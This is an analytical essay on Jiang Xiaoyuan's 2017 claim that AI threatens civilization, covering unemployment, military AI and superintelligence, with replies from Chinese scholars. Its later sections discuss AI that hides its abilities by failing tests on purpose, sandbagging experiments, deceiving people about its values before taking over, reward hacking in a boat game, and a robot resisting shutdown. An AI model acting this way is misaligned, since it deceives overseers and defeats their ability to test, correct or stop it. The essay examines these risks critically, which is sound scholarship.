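# Jiang Xiaoyuan's argument that AI threatens civilization and must be restrained

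## Who Jiang Xiaoyuan is and what the 2017 article claims

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2017 he published "人工智能：威胁人类文明的科技之火" ("Artificial intelligence: the technological fire that threatens human civilization") in the journal 探索与争鸣 (Exploration and Free Views). He argued that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity in the near, medium and long term, and that countries should restrict it internationally, as they restrict nuclear weapons. Jiang holds a strong form of what Chinese writers call the AI threat thesis (人工智能威胁论), the view that AI endangers humanity as a whole. Many people who worry about AI want researchers to make it safer, but Jiang doubts that they should be building some of it at all.

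### A historian's quarrel with science

Jiang's position on AI grew out of a wider opposition to scientism, the belief that science is always good and can answer every question. At a public debate in Shanghai in July 2017, he said that people used to think of science and technology as boundlessly good, but now had to consider the dangers too, and that some technologies had to be stopped at the source. He also accepted being described as a technological pessimist. The Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao (文汇报) printed the debate as *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017).

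Much of his research in the years before the article concerned the British journal *Nature*. He and his colleague Mu Yunqiu (穆蕴秋) had set out to study science fiction as part of the history of science, and they found that *Nature* printed a good deal of it. Jiang told 澎湃新闻 (The Paper, a Shanghai news site) that they had picked the journal as one case among others, and that the way it actually worked was quite unlike the lofty image Chinese academics had of it. They began publishing papers on the subject in 2013 and included some of them in a book, *Nature杂志与科幻百年* (*Nature* and a century of science fiction).

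Reading *Nature*'s fiction led Jiang and Mu to the impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles. In *江晓原：我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* ("We can no longer kneel before the impact factor!"), a lecture from February 2017, Jiang (2017) recalled that they had come upon an article promoting the measure and decided to investigate. He described *Nature* as skilled at marketing and said it had promoted itself to Chinese scientists since the 1990s with free copies and abstracts in Chinese. Ten years before the lecture, he said, a paper in *Nature* could earn its author 250,000 to 300,000 yuan in prize money at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities.

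Jiang sees science as a human institution with money and prestige at stake, so he gives little weight to a researcher's assurance that the research is harmless. His critique of journal rankings reflects this view, though it is not about AI and does not prove anything about it.

Jiang's background also includes science fiction, which he reads and reviews as a serious way of thinking about science. His 2012 essay *善可有恶果，恶可有善因* ("Good can bear evil fruit, evil can have good causes") reviews a novel by the Chinese writer Wang Jinkang in which God turns out to be an extraterrestrial. The essay also discusses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why aliens, if they exist, have not turned up by now.

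By 2015 he and Mu had finished translating an anthology of stories from *Nature*, ten or so of them about AI. A Wenhui Bao reporter interviewed him that April for an article that the magazine 科技导报 (Science & Technology Review) later reprinted. According to 科技导报's *智能机器人会超越人类吗* (2015), most of the stories ended in absurdity, with an undertone of unease. Jiang attributed this to something like an unwritten rule in the West between science fiction writers and frontier researchers, under which the writers question the research and imagine the bad futures it might bring. He added that the writers in *Nature* also followed the current Western fashion.

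The reporter concluded that the worry about AI was therefore not baseless. That inference is weak. If, as Jiang himself explains, fiction is expected by convention to imagine bad outcomes, then ten gloomy stories are about what one would expect whether or not AI is dangerous. They show that the worry circulates among readers and writers close to science, and they may point to risks that researchers would rather not discuss, but they are not evidence of how likely those risks are. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a stronger criticism of films in *阐释的偏差*. Xu argues that films have won AI publicity and, indirectly, money, but that they depict it with bodies and abilities it mostly lacks, and so leave the public with needless hopes or panic. Xu is writing about films in general, and a short story in a scientific journal differs from a Hollywood film about robots.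 Still, Jiang draws on both, so the objection applies to him at least in part.

At the July 2017 debate, Jiang described a new book, *今天让科学做什么* (roughly, What should we have science do today?), in which he sorts science and technology into four types. He named two of them: highly controversial work that is unnecessary, and highly controversial work that people now have no choice but to do. He put AI in the second group. This makes his position more awkward than a simple call to end AI research. He says that some technologies must be stopped at the source but that people cannot decline AI for now, and his proposal for international restriction has to be consistent with both statements.

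### From strong AI to superintelligence

Jiang's long-range worry is about strong AI and superintelligence. In this Chinese debate, strong AI (强人工智能) means AI with general human-level intelligence, unlike weak or narrow AI, which does specific tasks such as playing a board game or recognising a face. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used the term in 2016 for AI that matches or even exceeds human intelligence; he is quoted in a survey of the dispute by Zhu Yehua (2017), *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点*. Some authors also take strong AI to include consciousness. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, writes in *人工智能时代的人文主义*, an essay on humanism, that it would far surpass humans in every respect and might dominate, enslave or even exterminate them.

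If strong AI must be conscious by definition, anyone who thinks machine consciousness is impossible can dismiss the whole sequence at its first step. That objection does not apply if strong AI only has to perform as well as people do, because the argument is then about what machines can do.

In the 2015 interview, Jiang said that getting from weak to strong AI might take several decades. He cited other people's forecasts for the step from strong AI to superintelligence, which ranged from two to thirty years, and said everyone agreed that this step would be very fast. If humans lost control, he said, they would start to lose it with strong AI and would have lost it completely by the time of superintelligence. He offered as an illustration the film *Lucy*, whose heroine's mental powers grow without limit and whose knowledge expands rapidly once she crosses a certain threshold.

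The forecasts do not quite support the agreement he reports. Thirty years is not very fast. It is about as long as the "several decades" he allowed for the previous step, and the longest forecast is fifteen times the shortest. His case for a sudden loss of control therefore depends on the short forecasts being right, and in the interview he gave no reason to prefer them. He did argue that if control starts to slip at the strong AI stage, restricting AI only once superintelligence arrives would be too late, however long the interval between the two.

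He also rejected the idea that something humans make could never surpass them. He pointed out that no theorem proves this and that children are often cleverer than their parents. Because breakthroughs come without warning, the current weakness of machines did little to reassure him. He considered AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humans were doing.

Jiang's most concrete example was a game-playing program on his own computer. It kept learning from strong players' games on the internet and improved until he seldom beat it. Then he found an old opening from the Ming dynasty that was missing from the online records, and using it raised his share of wins from under 20% to 70%. He supposed that a programmer could fix the weakness by adding a rule that told the program to learn from an opponent after repeated losses, but he asked whether the program could come up with such a rule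 by itself. If anyone found a case of that, he said, it would mean that AI had learned to learn on its own, and that would be frightening. He conceded that the matter was rather mysterious and that evidence was hard to come by. His own story shows a limit of one program, not the ability he feared.

Jiang's argument assumes that AI advances from narrow to general to super, with less time between the later stages than the earlier ones. Yang Qingfeng, who works on the ethics of technology at Fudan, has since questioned this assumption. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, Yang (2025) argues that the progression is not continuous because it contains breaks, as when AI changes from a tool into an agent. This criticism both weakens and supports Jiang's case. Such breaks make it harder to forecast superintelligence by extending a trend, and that includes forecasts that it will arrive soon. But they also mean that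 a long run of harmless tools is poor evidence about what comes after them, which is close to what Jiang has been saying.

### China in 2017

The article appeared in a year when the Chinese press covered AI heavily. In late April, the physicist Stephen Hawking addressed the GMIC technology conference in Beijing by video. According to the transcript, *霍金最新演讲:让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* (霍金 [Hawking], 2017), he said powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. His short-term concerns were driverless cars, autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without a human decision each time), privacy and lost jobs. In the long term, he feared superintelligent systems that humans could not control. He also spoke of nuclear weapons and the special responsibility of the scientists who invented them, and he asked his listeners to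 support international treaties.

Hawking's view overlaps considerably with Jiang's. Both describe the same dangers, separate them by time frame, and even use the nuclear example. But they differ in temperament, as Hawking called himself an optimist at heart and wanted research into how to keep AI under control so that people could enjoy its benefits.

A month later AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, beat the leading Chinese player Ke Jie by three games to none. It had already beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yu Hai, a sociologist at Fudan, observed that summer that Ke's defeat had made many people worry about human dignity.

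Zhu's survey, published in July, described opinion as polarized. Zhu placed Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Chinese technology investor Kai-Fu Lee (李开复) on the alarmed side. Musk had just told American state governors that AI was the greatest threat facing civilization. The people on the other side were engineers. John Cioffi, known as the father of the DSL internet connection, told a conference in China that there was no need yet to worry about the threat thesis. Wang Feiyue, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called AI a new kind of tool.

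The two sides were sometimes discussing different dangers. Lee feared economic imbalance and a shift in world power, but he too called AI a tool and denied that it was a form of intelligence. Cioffi and Deng were responding to the fear that machines were about to overtake people, so a reader could agree with both Lee and Deng. Jiang's argument is easier to attack than Lee's or Deng's because he has to defend two claims, that AI is an economic danger and that machines could outgrow human control.

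Jiang called for restraint while the Chinese government was promoting AI and investment in it was rising. The government issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, and later annual work reports gave AI development an important place, as Liu Haijun (2021) notes in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, a Marxist study of AI and labour. The news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) announced that a new era of AI had truly arrived, and counted 107 Chinese AI projects that had raised about 20.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2017, 48.6% more than in the whole of 2016.

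### The article's outline

Jiang argues in the article that AI threatens human civilization, and he divides the threats into near, medium and long term. They are mass unemployment, the military use of AI, and a superintelligence or a revolt, in which AI systems act for their own ends against the people who built or use them. As a remedy, he proposes an international restriction on AI modelled on the treatment of nuclear weapons.

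Jiang had already used the title's image of fire in conversation. In July 2017, Yu quoted him as saying that humanity was playing with the two most dangerous fires, biotechnology and AI. The 2015 interview also pairs biotechnology with AI, but doesn't use the image of fire.

The reasoning behind each danger comes from Jiang's spoken remarks in the 2015 interview and the July 2017 debate, not from the text of the article. He touched on all three dangers in those remarks but did not sort them into periods, so the remarks cannot establish which danger belongs to which term. If anything, he connected the dangers. At the debate he said that widespread unemployment, the first danger, would make society irreversibly unstable and could end with the last, AI destroying humanity.

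In the 2015 interview, the reporter groups the worries differently again, by kind: harm from misuse and technical faults, dependence on computers that deprives human life of meaning, and AI that turns on people.

### The 2017 Shanghai roundtable

The debate of 8 July 2017 closed a series of public lectures run by Wenhui Bao and drew about 300 people. Wei Hui, a professor of computer science at Fudan, opened with a talk on AI twenty years after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Wei works on brain-inspired computing (类脑), the attempt to build computers or algorithms that copy how the brain works. After the talk, Yu led a discussion with Wei, Jiang and Lin Longnian, a neuroscientist at East China Normal University.

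The newspaper billed the event as a heated debate between two scholars of the humanities, Jiang and Yu, and two natural scientists. It printed the roundtable on 18 July, and Wei's lecture and the audience's questions appeared a day later (文汇报, 2017). One engineer asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said in Beijing two days before the debate that organic humans would gradually come to an end. Wei and Lin had a rare chance in this controversy to answer Jiang in person, and he could question them about their own work.

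## Job losses and military AI

According to Jiang, when people worry about losing their jobs, AI experts give what he calls the classic answer, that a new technology removes some jobs and creates others. But the experts also say that AI will be able to do more than 90% of jobs. In the July 2017 debate, as Wenhui Bao printed it, Jiang asked whether the new jobs fall within that 90%. If they do, AI will take them as well. He inferred that unemployment would become widespread, and that society would then become unstable and be unable to recover.

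### The 90% argument

The number of new tasks needed to replace jobs lost to AI depends on what share of the new tasks AI can also do. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each employing one person, and AI takes over 90 of them. Replacing those jobs takes 90 new tasks if people do all of them, and 180 if they do half. If AI can do 90% of the new tasks too, as Jiang suspects, it takes 900, so the economy has to grow to ten times its original number of tasks to keep everyone employed.

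Growth of that kind is possible over the long term, but it may not come when expected. Jiang is right that "new jobs will appear" is not an answer unless someone explains why people, rather than machines, will do them.

Employers create jobs for people only where people are cheaper or better than machines, or where customers want a person. The new human jobs will therefore not be a random sample of all new tasks, so the 90% figure does not automatically apply to them. But we can't infer from this how many such jobs there will be or what they will pay.

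The weaker step in Jiang's argument is from what AI could do to what it will do. Suppose AI could do 90 of 100 tasks, but cost, law and habit lead employers to hand over only two a year. The economy would then need two new human tasks a year to replace them. Even if only one new task in ten went to humans, as Jiang pessimistically assumes, that would require 20 new tasks a year rather than 900 at once. Mass unemployment therefore depends on how fast employers approach the 90% ceiling, which Jiang did not estimate.

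He did not say which experts he had in mind either. Liu collects several forecasts that measure different things. Researchers at Oxford examined 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk. One Chinese estimate is that AI will affect about 77% of the country's workers within 20 years, or about 66% excluding farming. Kai-Fu Lee and a co-author did use the figure 90%, but only for a few occupations, such as translators, drivers and security guards. They expected AI to affect about half of all human work within ten years. Jobs that AI affects are not necessarily replaced, and forecasts of actual losses differed widely. The consultancy PwC predicted that AI would completely replace 38% of American jobs by 2030. In 2016 the World Economic Forum predicted that 15 major countries would lose 7.1 million jobs in five years, a small fraction of their workforces.

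Scientists still give the classic answer, as Wang Feiyue does in *渲染AI带来的就业焦虑,大可不必* ("There is no need to play up job anxiety over AI"), an opinion piece from autumn 2025. He says flatly that AI will not leave people unemployed. Many familiar jobs will disappear, he writes, but activities that nobody now counts as work will become jobs, and these will suit human nature better. That last point could begin a reply to Jiang, since people may prefer other people for such work, but Wang presents it as a prediction and does not explain why AI could not do the new jobs.

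Liu is less confident about where displaced workers would go. Earlier technological revolutions moved people from farms to factories and then to services. AI reaches into services and mental work, and removes mid-level jobs first. Some of those workers can move down to manual jobs that need flexibility, but Liu thinks they have almost no chance of moving up into highly creative ones. This is a better argument for Jiang's conclusion than the 90% figure, because it is about which jobs particular workers could move to.

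### Robots that only cut costs

Jiang told the audience that China led the world in using industrial robots, and that people celebrating this should also consider that large numbers of workers might lose their jobs. He said local governments could consider robots that bring a new generation of production technology, but should not encourage robots that merely lower costs, because the harm may outweigh the benefit.

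This advice rests only on the premise that the city, not the factory owner, bears the lost wages and social trouble, so it does not depend on the 90% figure. Firms could still buy robots with their own money. The advice would be hard to apply, though, because a robot that welds more precisely usually replaces welders too, so almost any manufacturer could describe a cost-cutting purchase as an upgrade. If a city withholds support, its factories may also lose orders to factories in cities that provide it.

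Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, defend a similar principle in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* (on what AI development can and should do). They hold that not everything technically possible ought to be done, and that AI development must leave human beings a useful role. Jiang's test for robots is one attempt to turn this principle into policy.

### The Marxist reply

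Marxist scholars in China object that arguments like Jiang's blame the machine for what its owners do with it. Yuan Wei (2021), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Is AI to rule or serve human beings?"), argues that the benefits and harms of AI come from its use, which is determined by the mode of production, meaning above all who owns the machines, but also the values that go with that ownership. In his view, when private owners seek profit, AI puts more people out of work than older machines did because it can replace some mental labour. Under socialism, the same machines would shorten the working day and leave people free to develop their abilities. He accepts that some risks would remain, such as people using AI to attack one another, but considers them smaller and controllable.

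Liu reaches a similar conclusion through Marx's *Capital*. Liu writes that the problem with unemployment is the loss of income, not the lack of work itself. Capitalist firms also benefit from having unemployed people, who hold down the wages of those in work and can be rehired in a boom. Competition pushes each firm to replace workers before its rivals do.

Neither Yuan Wei nor Liu names Jiang. Yuan Wei takes Hawking and the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang as examples of the worried side, and he cites a different article from the 2017 volume of the journal that printed Jiang's. Their arguments still bear on Jiang's, and Liu's account of competition partly supports it by giving a reason Jiang left out why firms would automate whatever they profitably could. The Marxist objection is to Jiang's last step, from unemployment to permanent instability. In the example above, ten people's worth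 of work remains for 100 people. With the same technology, they could share that work, each working a tenth of the old hours, or ten could work full time while 90 had no work.

The dispute is therefore about what happens to income. Yuan Wei writes that China's socialist system gives it an incomparable advantage and has fundamentally defused the major risks of AI, but he offers no employment data for this. Jiang was talking about Chinese local governments and factories, and if a factory there replaces workers with robots to save on wages, those workers still need an income, even in an officially socialist economy. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more cautious. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he expects disruption and recommends improving the welfare system and the household registration system, which ties many public services to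 a person's official place of residence. China would hardly need those reforms if it had already removed the danger.

### Employment since 2025

Evidence about actual employment is better than it was in 2017, though it covers only the early years of generative AI. Wang mentions a report that AI had cut customer service and software jobs for Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16%, but he complains that many such reports blame AI for ordinary changes in an industry.

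Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tried to address that complaint in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, so that an employer's bad year would not look like an effect of AI. In the paper's first version, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen by a comparable amount.

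A Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found much less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Both results can be true, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its current staff. Both studies used data from before the AI agents of 2026, which can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so neither is a good guide to how those agents will affect jobs.

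The Chinese evidence closest to Jiang's concern is about industrial robots. In *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022), Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang followed people in a national household survey and compared those whose local industries were more and less exposed to robots. Employment and hourly earnings were lower where exposure was higher, especially for the less educated, and those who kept their jobs worked longer hours.

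That is awkward for Yuan Wei, because he attributes to capitalism the pattern in which some people lose their jobs while others work more. It gives some support to Jiang's advice to local governments, but it does not come near showing that 90% of workers will lose their jobs, or that a society cannot recover from such losses.

### The case against military AI

The second danger in Jiang's article is the military use of AI. At the 2017 debate, he said that military AI was what the Americans were keenest on, and he compared this to the original development of the atom bomb. He conceded that China might have to build such systems too. The comparison explains why he expects an arms race, but not why AI weapons would be so dangerous.

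Other Chinese scholars have described how military AI could be dangerous. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究*, a survey of AI risks, describes how an enemy could corrupt military maps or forge an order to attack, causing commanders to respond to an attack that is not happening. Huang Zhong (2020), in *智能武器* ("Intelligent weapons"), argues that a state with a lead in AI would be more willing to use or threaten to use strategic nuclear weapons, while a state losing an AI war on the battlefield might use small nuclear weapons to save itself. Huang also thinks a new arms race is unavoidable.

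Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) disagree in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (on AI and the form of war). They call current AI a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. It makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets forces fight as decentralized networks, and speeds up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They think these changes strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers without affecting nuclear stability.

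The disagreement is largely about whether AI can find a country's hidden weapons. Nuclear deterrence is stable when each side knows that enough of the other's missiles would survive a first strike to hit back. If AI can pick out submarines and mobile launchers in sensor data, each side becomes less sure of this, and a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire early. Jingdong Yuan (2026) reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese analysts now fear AI-assisted US surveillance might locate China's land- and sea-based nuclear forces. They also worry that AI will shorten the time for decisions and make mistaken assessments from poor data, and that neither side will be able to predict what the other's systems will do. The analysts cannot say how likely any of this is to lead to war, but their concerns undercut Jia and Wang's conclusion that nuclear stability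 is unaffected.

Yuan Wei and Liu extend their reply to weapons. Yuan Wei argues that capitalist states have conflicting interests and that the danger of war will last as long as capitalism does. Liu says the threat from intelligent machines is really a threat that people pose to other people. That may explain why states build the weapons, but it is less helpful for understanding an accident between two automated systems, which could escalate before anyone on either side had decided to fight.

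### Military use and human control in 2026

Armies now use AI to process large amounts of data, detect threats and help select targets. Jingdong Yuan cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which killed much of the country's top leadership in the first hours, to show how deeply AI has entered military operations. These systems differ from autonomous weapons because a person may still approve each attack. But a person who has only seconds to approve a target that software has chosen may add little to the decision.

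China is also building such systems. The shift to "intelligentised" warfare is a main part of its armed forces' plans for 2027 and 2035. Jingdong Yuan lists robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uncrewed vehicles on land, in the air and under water, and software to help commanders make decisions. He judges that China is rapidly narrowing the American lead. Jiang's prediction that military AI would become a contest between great powers has proved largely accurate.

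In March 2026, Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin (no known connection to Jiang Xiaoyuan) responded to a question about reports that the United States had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran and wanted technology companies to allow its military unrestricted use. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, objected to letting algorithms decide over life and death, and said that China would work with other countries through the United Nations.

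The principle goes some way towards what Jiang wants, but the statement does not define human control. The term could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that someone launches the weapon and can call it back. A government could keep developing a wide range of weapons under the second meaning.

The Geneva talks meant to settle such questions made very little progress for years. Wang Yanyu recounts that in July 2018 about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed putting fully autonomous weapons into formal negotiations, and the meeting produced only non-binding recommendations. In 2019 the UN's expert group asked only that such weapons comply with international humanitarian law. Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen, Chen Qi and colleagues (2023),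 in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (on AI and international security), compared proposals ranging from borrowing arms control methods to completely banning lethal autonomous weapons, and concluded that none could prevail in the short term.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

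The agreement shows that states with competing military programmes can at least begin to write common rules, which is more than Zhu and colleagues had reason to expect in 2023. It still falls far short of the restriction Jiang proposed. Rules for weapons that choose their own targets might not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, one of the main ways armies already use AI.

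## Whether AI could turn against humanity

The weapons under discussion in Geneva would pursue aims that an army had chosen. Jiang's long-term fear is that AI will pursue aims of its own. His remarks in 2015 and 2017 add up to an argument like this:

1. AI may come to exceed people in nearly every intellectual task.
2. An AI that does so may have ends of its own that conflict with human ones.
3. By the time people notice, they may be unable to stop it.
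4. AI might therefore destroy humanity, so people should weigh the danger before they build such systems.

Jiang's premises are claims about what may happen, so the conclusion is only that a catastrophe is possible. Jiang gave no probabilities. If each of the three steps had an even chance of happening once the previous one had happened, the chance of catastrophe would be one in eight. At one in ten per step, it would be one in a thousand. Jiang could answer that even a one-in-a-thousand chance is too great a risk to humanity's survival.

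Jiang said least about why an AI would have hostile goals. In July 2017, an audience member asked him whether people and machines could evolve together. According to 文汇报 (2017), he replied that conscious machines might count as progress but would probably bring many unpredictable risks. His answer gives a reason to be careful with conscious machines but does not explain why one would turn on people.

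Jiang compared building AI to raising a tiger. The owners keep telling themselves that the tiger is small and a long way from eating anyone, when they should have considered the danger before deciding to raise it. The comparison holds only if AI will become dangerous as it develops, as a tiger cub does, and his critics dispute that.

Wei, the computer scientist on the panel, gave some support to Jiang's argument. When Jiang asked what he could do about accidents with driverless cars, Wei replied that researchers still understood such dangers poorly and would keep developing the technology. He described a design in which a car checks a traffic light's status on a website instead of using a camera. Anyone who hacked the site could cause a crash, he said, but a designer would want to try the idea because it was new. In Wenhui Bao's transcript, he adds that when risks are small or controllable,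 researchers think more about the technical challenge.

Lin, the neuroscientist, was blunter, saying that either humans would wipe out AI or AI would wipe out humans, with a 50% chance of each. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone would develop AI. Lin gave no basis for the figure, and having two possible outcomes does not make them equally likely. He also left out coexistence. Later that day he told a journalist that humanity was unlikely to cause its own extinction, because past extinctions had environmental causes and people had so far survived their own weapons. That is hard to reconcile with his 50% estimate. Past extinctions are also a poor guide to this risk, because no earlier species built weapons or computers.

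### Failing the Turing test on purpose

Jiang also suggested why people might notice too late. In the Turing test, a person holds a written conversation with a machine and with another human, and the machine passes if the person cannot tell which is which. Jiang said that an AI with truly bad intentions might adopt a secret rule to fail the test even though it could pass, to avoid putting people on their guard.

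He said this just after Wei had proposed that research stop short of human consciousness. Such a limit only works if someone can tell when a machine has reached it. Passing a test shows that a machine has an ability, but failing shows that it lacks the ability only if it was trying to pass.

The remark supports the premise that people may be unable to stop AI in time. It doesn't support the premise about hostile ends, because Jiang's imaginary AI has those from the start. Such an AI would also have to know what the test was for, predict how people would react and control its own answers. If passing and failing are both alarming, no result could reassure anyone. Testers need another way to tell whether a system lacks an ability or is hiding it, such as describing the same problem to it in different ways or reading the notes it writes while working.

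Reading the notes is getting harder. According to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), an account of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, models now reason while using outside tools, talking with different people and working alongside thousands of other AI agents. This makes it harder to keep the notes free of outside influence.

Other writers have described longer scenarios based on the same idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario for a takeover by superintelligence includes a stage of secret preparation. In *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, an article on AI governance, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue of Southeast University in Nanjing describe how attempts to give AI human values could have the opposite result. AI would first deceive people about its values, then people would hand over authority to it, and finally its values would colonize theirs. Their remedy, quite unlike Jiang's, is for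 people to treat AI as a second subject alongside humanity.

Since Jiang spoke, researchers have shown in experiments that AI models can deliberately underperform on a task. This makes his remark less fanciful than it was in 2017, though experiments designed to elicit the behaviour are a poor guide to how common it is elsewhere.

### Wei and Lin on what machines can become

Wei thought machines were nowhere near posing the danger Jiang described. In his lecture before the debate, he used the example of an old Chinese puzzle about a cage of chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 30 legs. He said a computer could easily solve the equations but would certainly fail if someone gave it the puzzle in words. He thought this was why a program from Chengdu had scored only 105 on the mathematics paper of that summer's university entrance exam.

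His explanation was that AI learns patterns without understanding them. In deep learning, a network of simple computing units compares its outputs with the right ones and adjusts its connections to minimize the error. Wei said a network could learn this way to predict numbers that obey Pythagoras's theorem without discovering the theorem. He thought AlphaGo succeeded because go has a standard board, clear rules and plenty of recorded games. People, by contrast, can handle an unfamiliar kind of egg carton, and they know they could be rougher with it if it held bolts.

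At the roundtable he said that most AI imitated only intelligent behaviour, not yet the workings of the brain. He listed three differences between the brain and deep learning. The cortex has two types of neuron, while a network's units are all alike. It has six layers, while a network may have over a hundred, and its regions send signals back as well as forward.

Wei then predicted that if people insisted on including deep learning in the road map for brain-inspired computing, it would fail within a few years, because it could not explain how the brain works. He may well be right about deep learning as a model of the brain, but this forecast doesn't cover whether deep learning would keep producing useful machines.

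But Wei also believed that AI had to imitate the brain to get much further, and the evidence has gone against him. He recalled that earlier researchers had defended programs based on logic by pointing out that engineers built aeroplanes only after they stopped copying birds. He thought the failure of those programs had sent the field back to the brain, but the aeroplane comparison was better than he allowed. According to 观察者网's report on Pachocki's essay, recent progress came mainly from more computing power, although many people had expected that machines would first need a new theory of the mind. The resulting systems write difficult programs and have refuted mathematical conjectures, so the chickens-and-rabbits problem is no longer an obstacle.

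Wei had also pointed out that AI researchers usually miss their targets. Turing expected a program to pass his test by 2000, and a machine beat the world chess champion about 30 years later than researchers had hoped. These misses are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, including the ones Jiang cited for superintelligence, but the chess victory shows that a predicted advance can still arrive late.

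Wei's claim that AI only imitates behaviour would not answer Jiang's argument even if it were true, because a program that imitates a hacker can still break into a computer. It is an objection to the idea that machines are becoming conscious, which Jiang needs only if an AI must be conscious to have hostile goals.

Lin was less willing to make predictions. He said scientists knew so little about how the brain works that he could hardly judge how far brain-inspired research would go. He thought more highly of deep learning than Wei did and called its layers a step forward, though certainly not the summit of AI. He also expected conscious robots to become a very important goal and countries to spend heavily on it. Scientists' ignorance about the brain is not reassuring, because engineers who do not know what produces consciousness cannot rule out creating it by accident.

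Lin came closer than Jiang to explaining where an AI's hostile goals might come from when someone asked him whether people might one day upload their minds to robots. He said that if engineers built a conscious robot and gave it the goal of keeping its body intact, it would do everything in its power to survive. Such a robot could resist being switched off without hating people. Its motive would come from its designers, who could choose not to give it that goal.

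### Films and all-knowing machines

Critics could object that Jiang, who is interested in science fiction, has taken his fears from stories. Xu Yingjin, who does not name Jiang, finds three errors in mainstream films about AI. The films show AI as a humanlike robot, they let it see everything and so oppress people, and they assume that it can easily talk and share feelings with humans. Viewers readily believe this because people tend to attribute a mind to anything that looks a little human.

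The objection applies to Jiang's "ill-intentioned" AI, which sounds like a film villain. It also applies to Wei, who used the films *I, Robot* and *A.I.* to argue for his limit on research into consciousness.

Xu argues that a powerful computer cannot judge what is best for everyone, because it would need an agreed map of all human knowledge and values, which people do not have. They do not even agree about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In *I, Robot*, a computer decides to get rid of some people for the good of the rest. Xu objects that its calculation counts people as consumers and leaves out that they also produce things, that populations age, and that people belong to nations and families.

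This shows that the computer reasons badly, but it could still be dangerous. Jiang's argument depends on AI being powerful and does not depend on its being wise. A machine that acts on a crude theory of human welfare is more frightening than one with a good theory.

Some of Xu's technical claims also soon became outdated. In August 2022 he wrote that a chatbot prepared to talk about the weather could not go on to discuss philosophy, and that language technology fell far short of the films. ChatGPT, released three months later, could discuss both subjects. His point about feelings has held up better, since a system that recognises a happy face need not be happy itself.

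### Goals without consciousness

Yu, the sociologist, thought AI would have to be conscious to pose this threat. He told the audience that Harari's prediction of inorganic beings replacing organic ones fails unless the inorganic beings are conscious. Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, takes the threat seriously without assuming that AI will be conscious.

Wang agrees that the idea of an AI awakening and setting out to control humanity is more philosophical than scientific. He worries about AI that can change its goals or form new ones, and then act on them. He calls this a kind of strong AI, although it is a narrower idea than human-level intelligence. This idea would fill the gap in Jiang's argument, because a machine could have its own goals without having experiences.

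In one of Wang's examples, a program behaved in a way its designers did not want. Researchers at OpenAI trained it to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points. It found that it could earn more by going round in circles, and it kept doing so even as its boat caught fire and hit other boats. The designers had wanted it to race, but it was pursuing the points they had given it rather than a new goal of its own.

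Wang lists seven ways in which AI might go further, including robots that share what they learn, devices that learn directly from their users, programs that rewrite their own code and systems with biological parts. The evidence for them is uneven. He cites a robot that twice tried to leave its laboratory within a week in 2016, but this doesn't show that the robot had decided to escape. He concludes that, given enough time, which could mean ten years or two hundred, AI that sets its own goals will very probably appear, because researchers are trying to make AI more autonomous.

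Wang also reports the view of Liu Yidong, a Chinese scholar of technological risk, that AI could endanger people well before it surpasses them at everything. If so, Jiang's argument does not require superintelligence, because an AI that was very good at hacking or designing viruses might be dangerous enough.

### AI that improves itself

In 2026, Chinese commentators worry most about AI that improves itself. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Wang cites, argues that if one AI can build a slightly better one, which can build a better one still, then enough generations will produce superintelligence.

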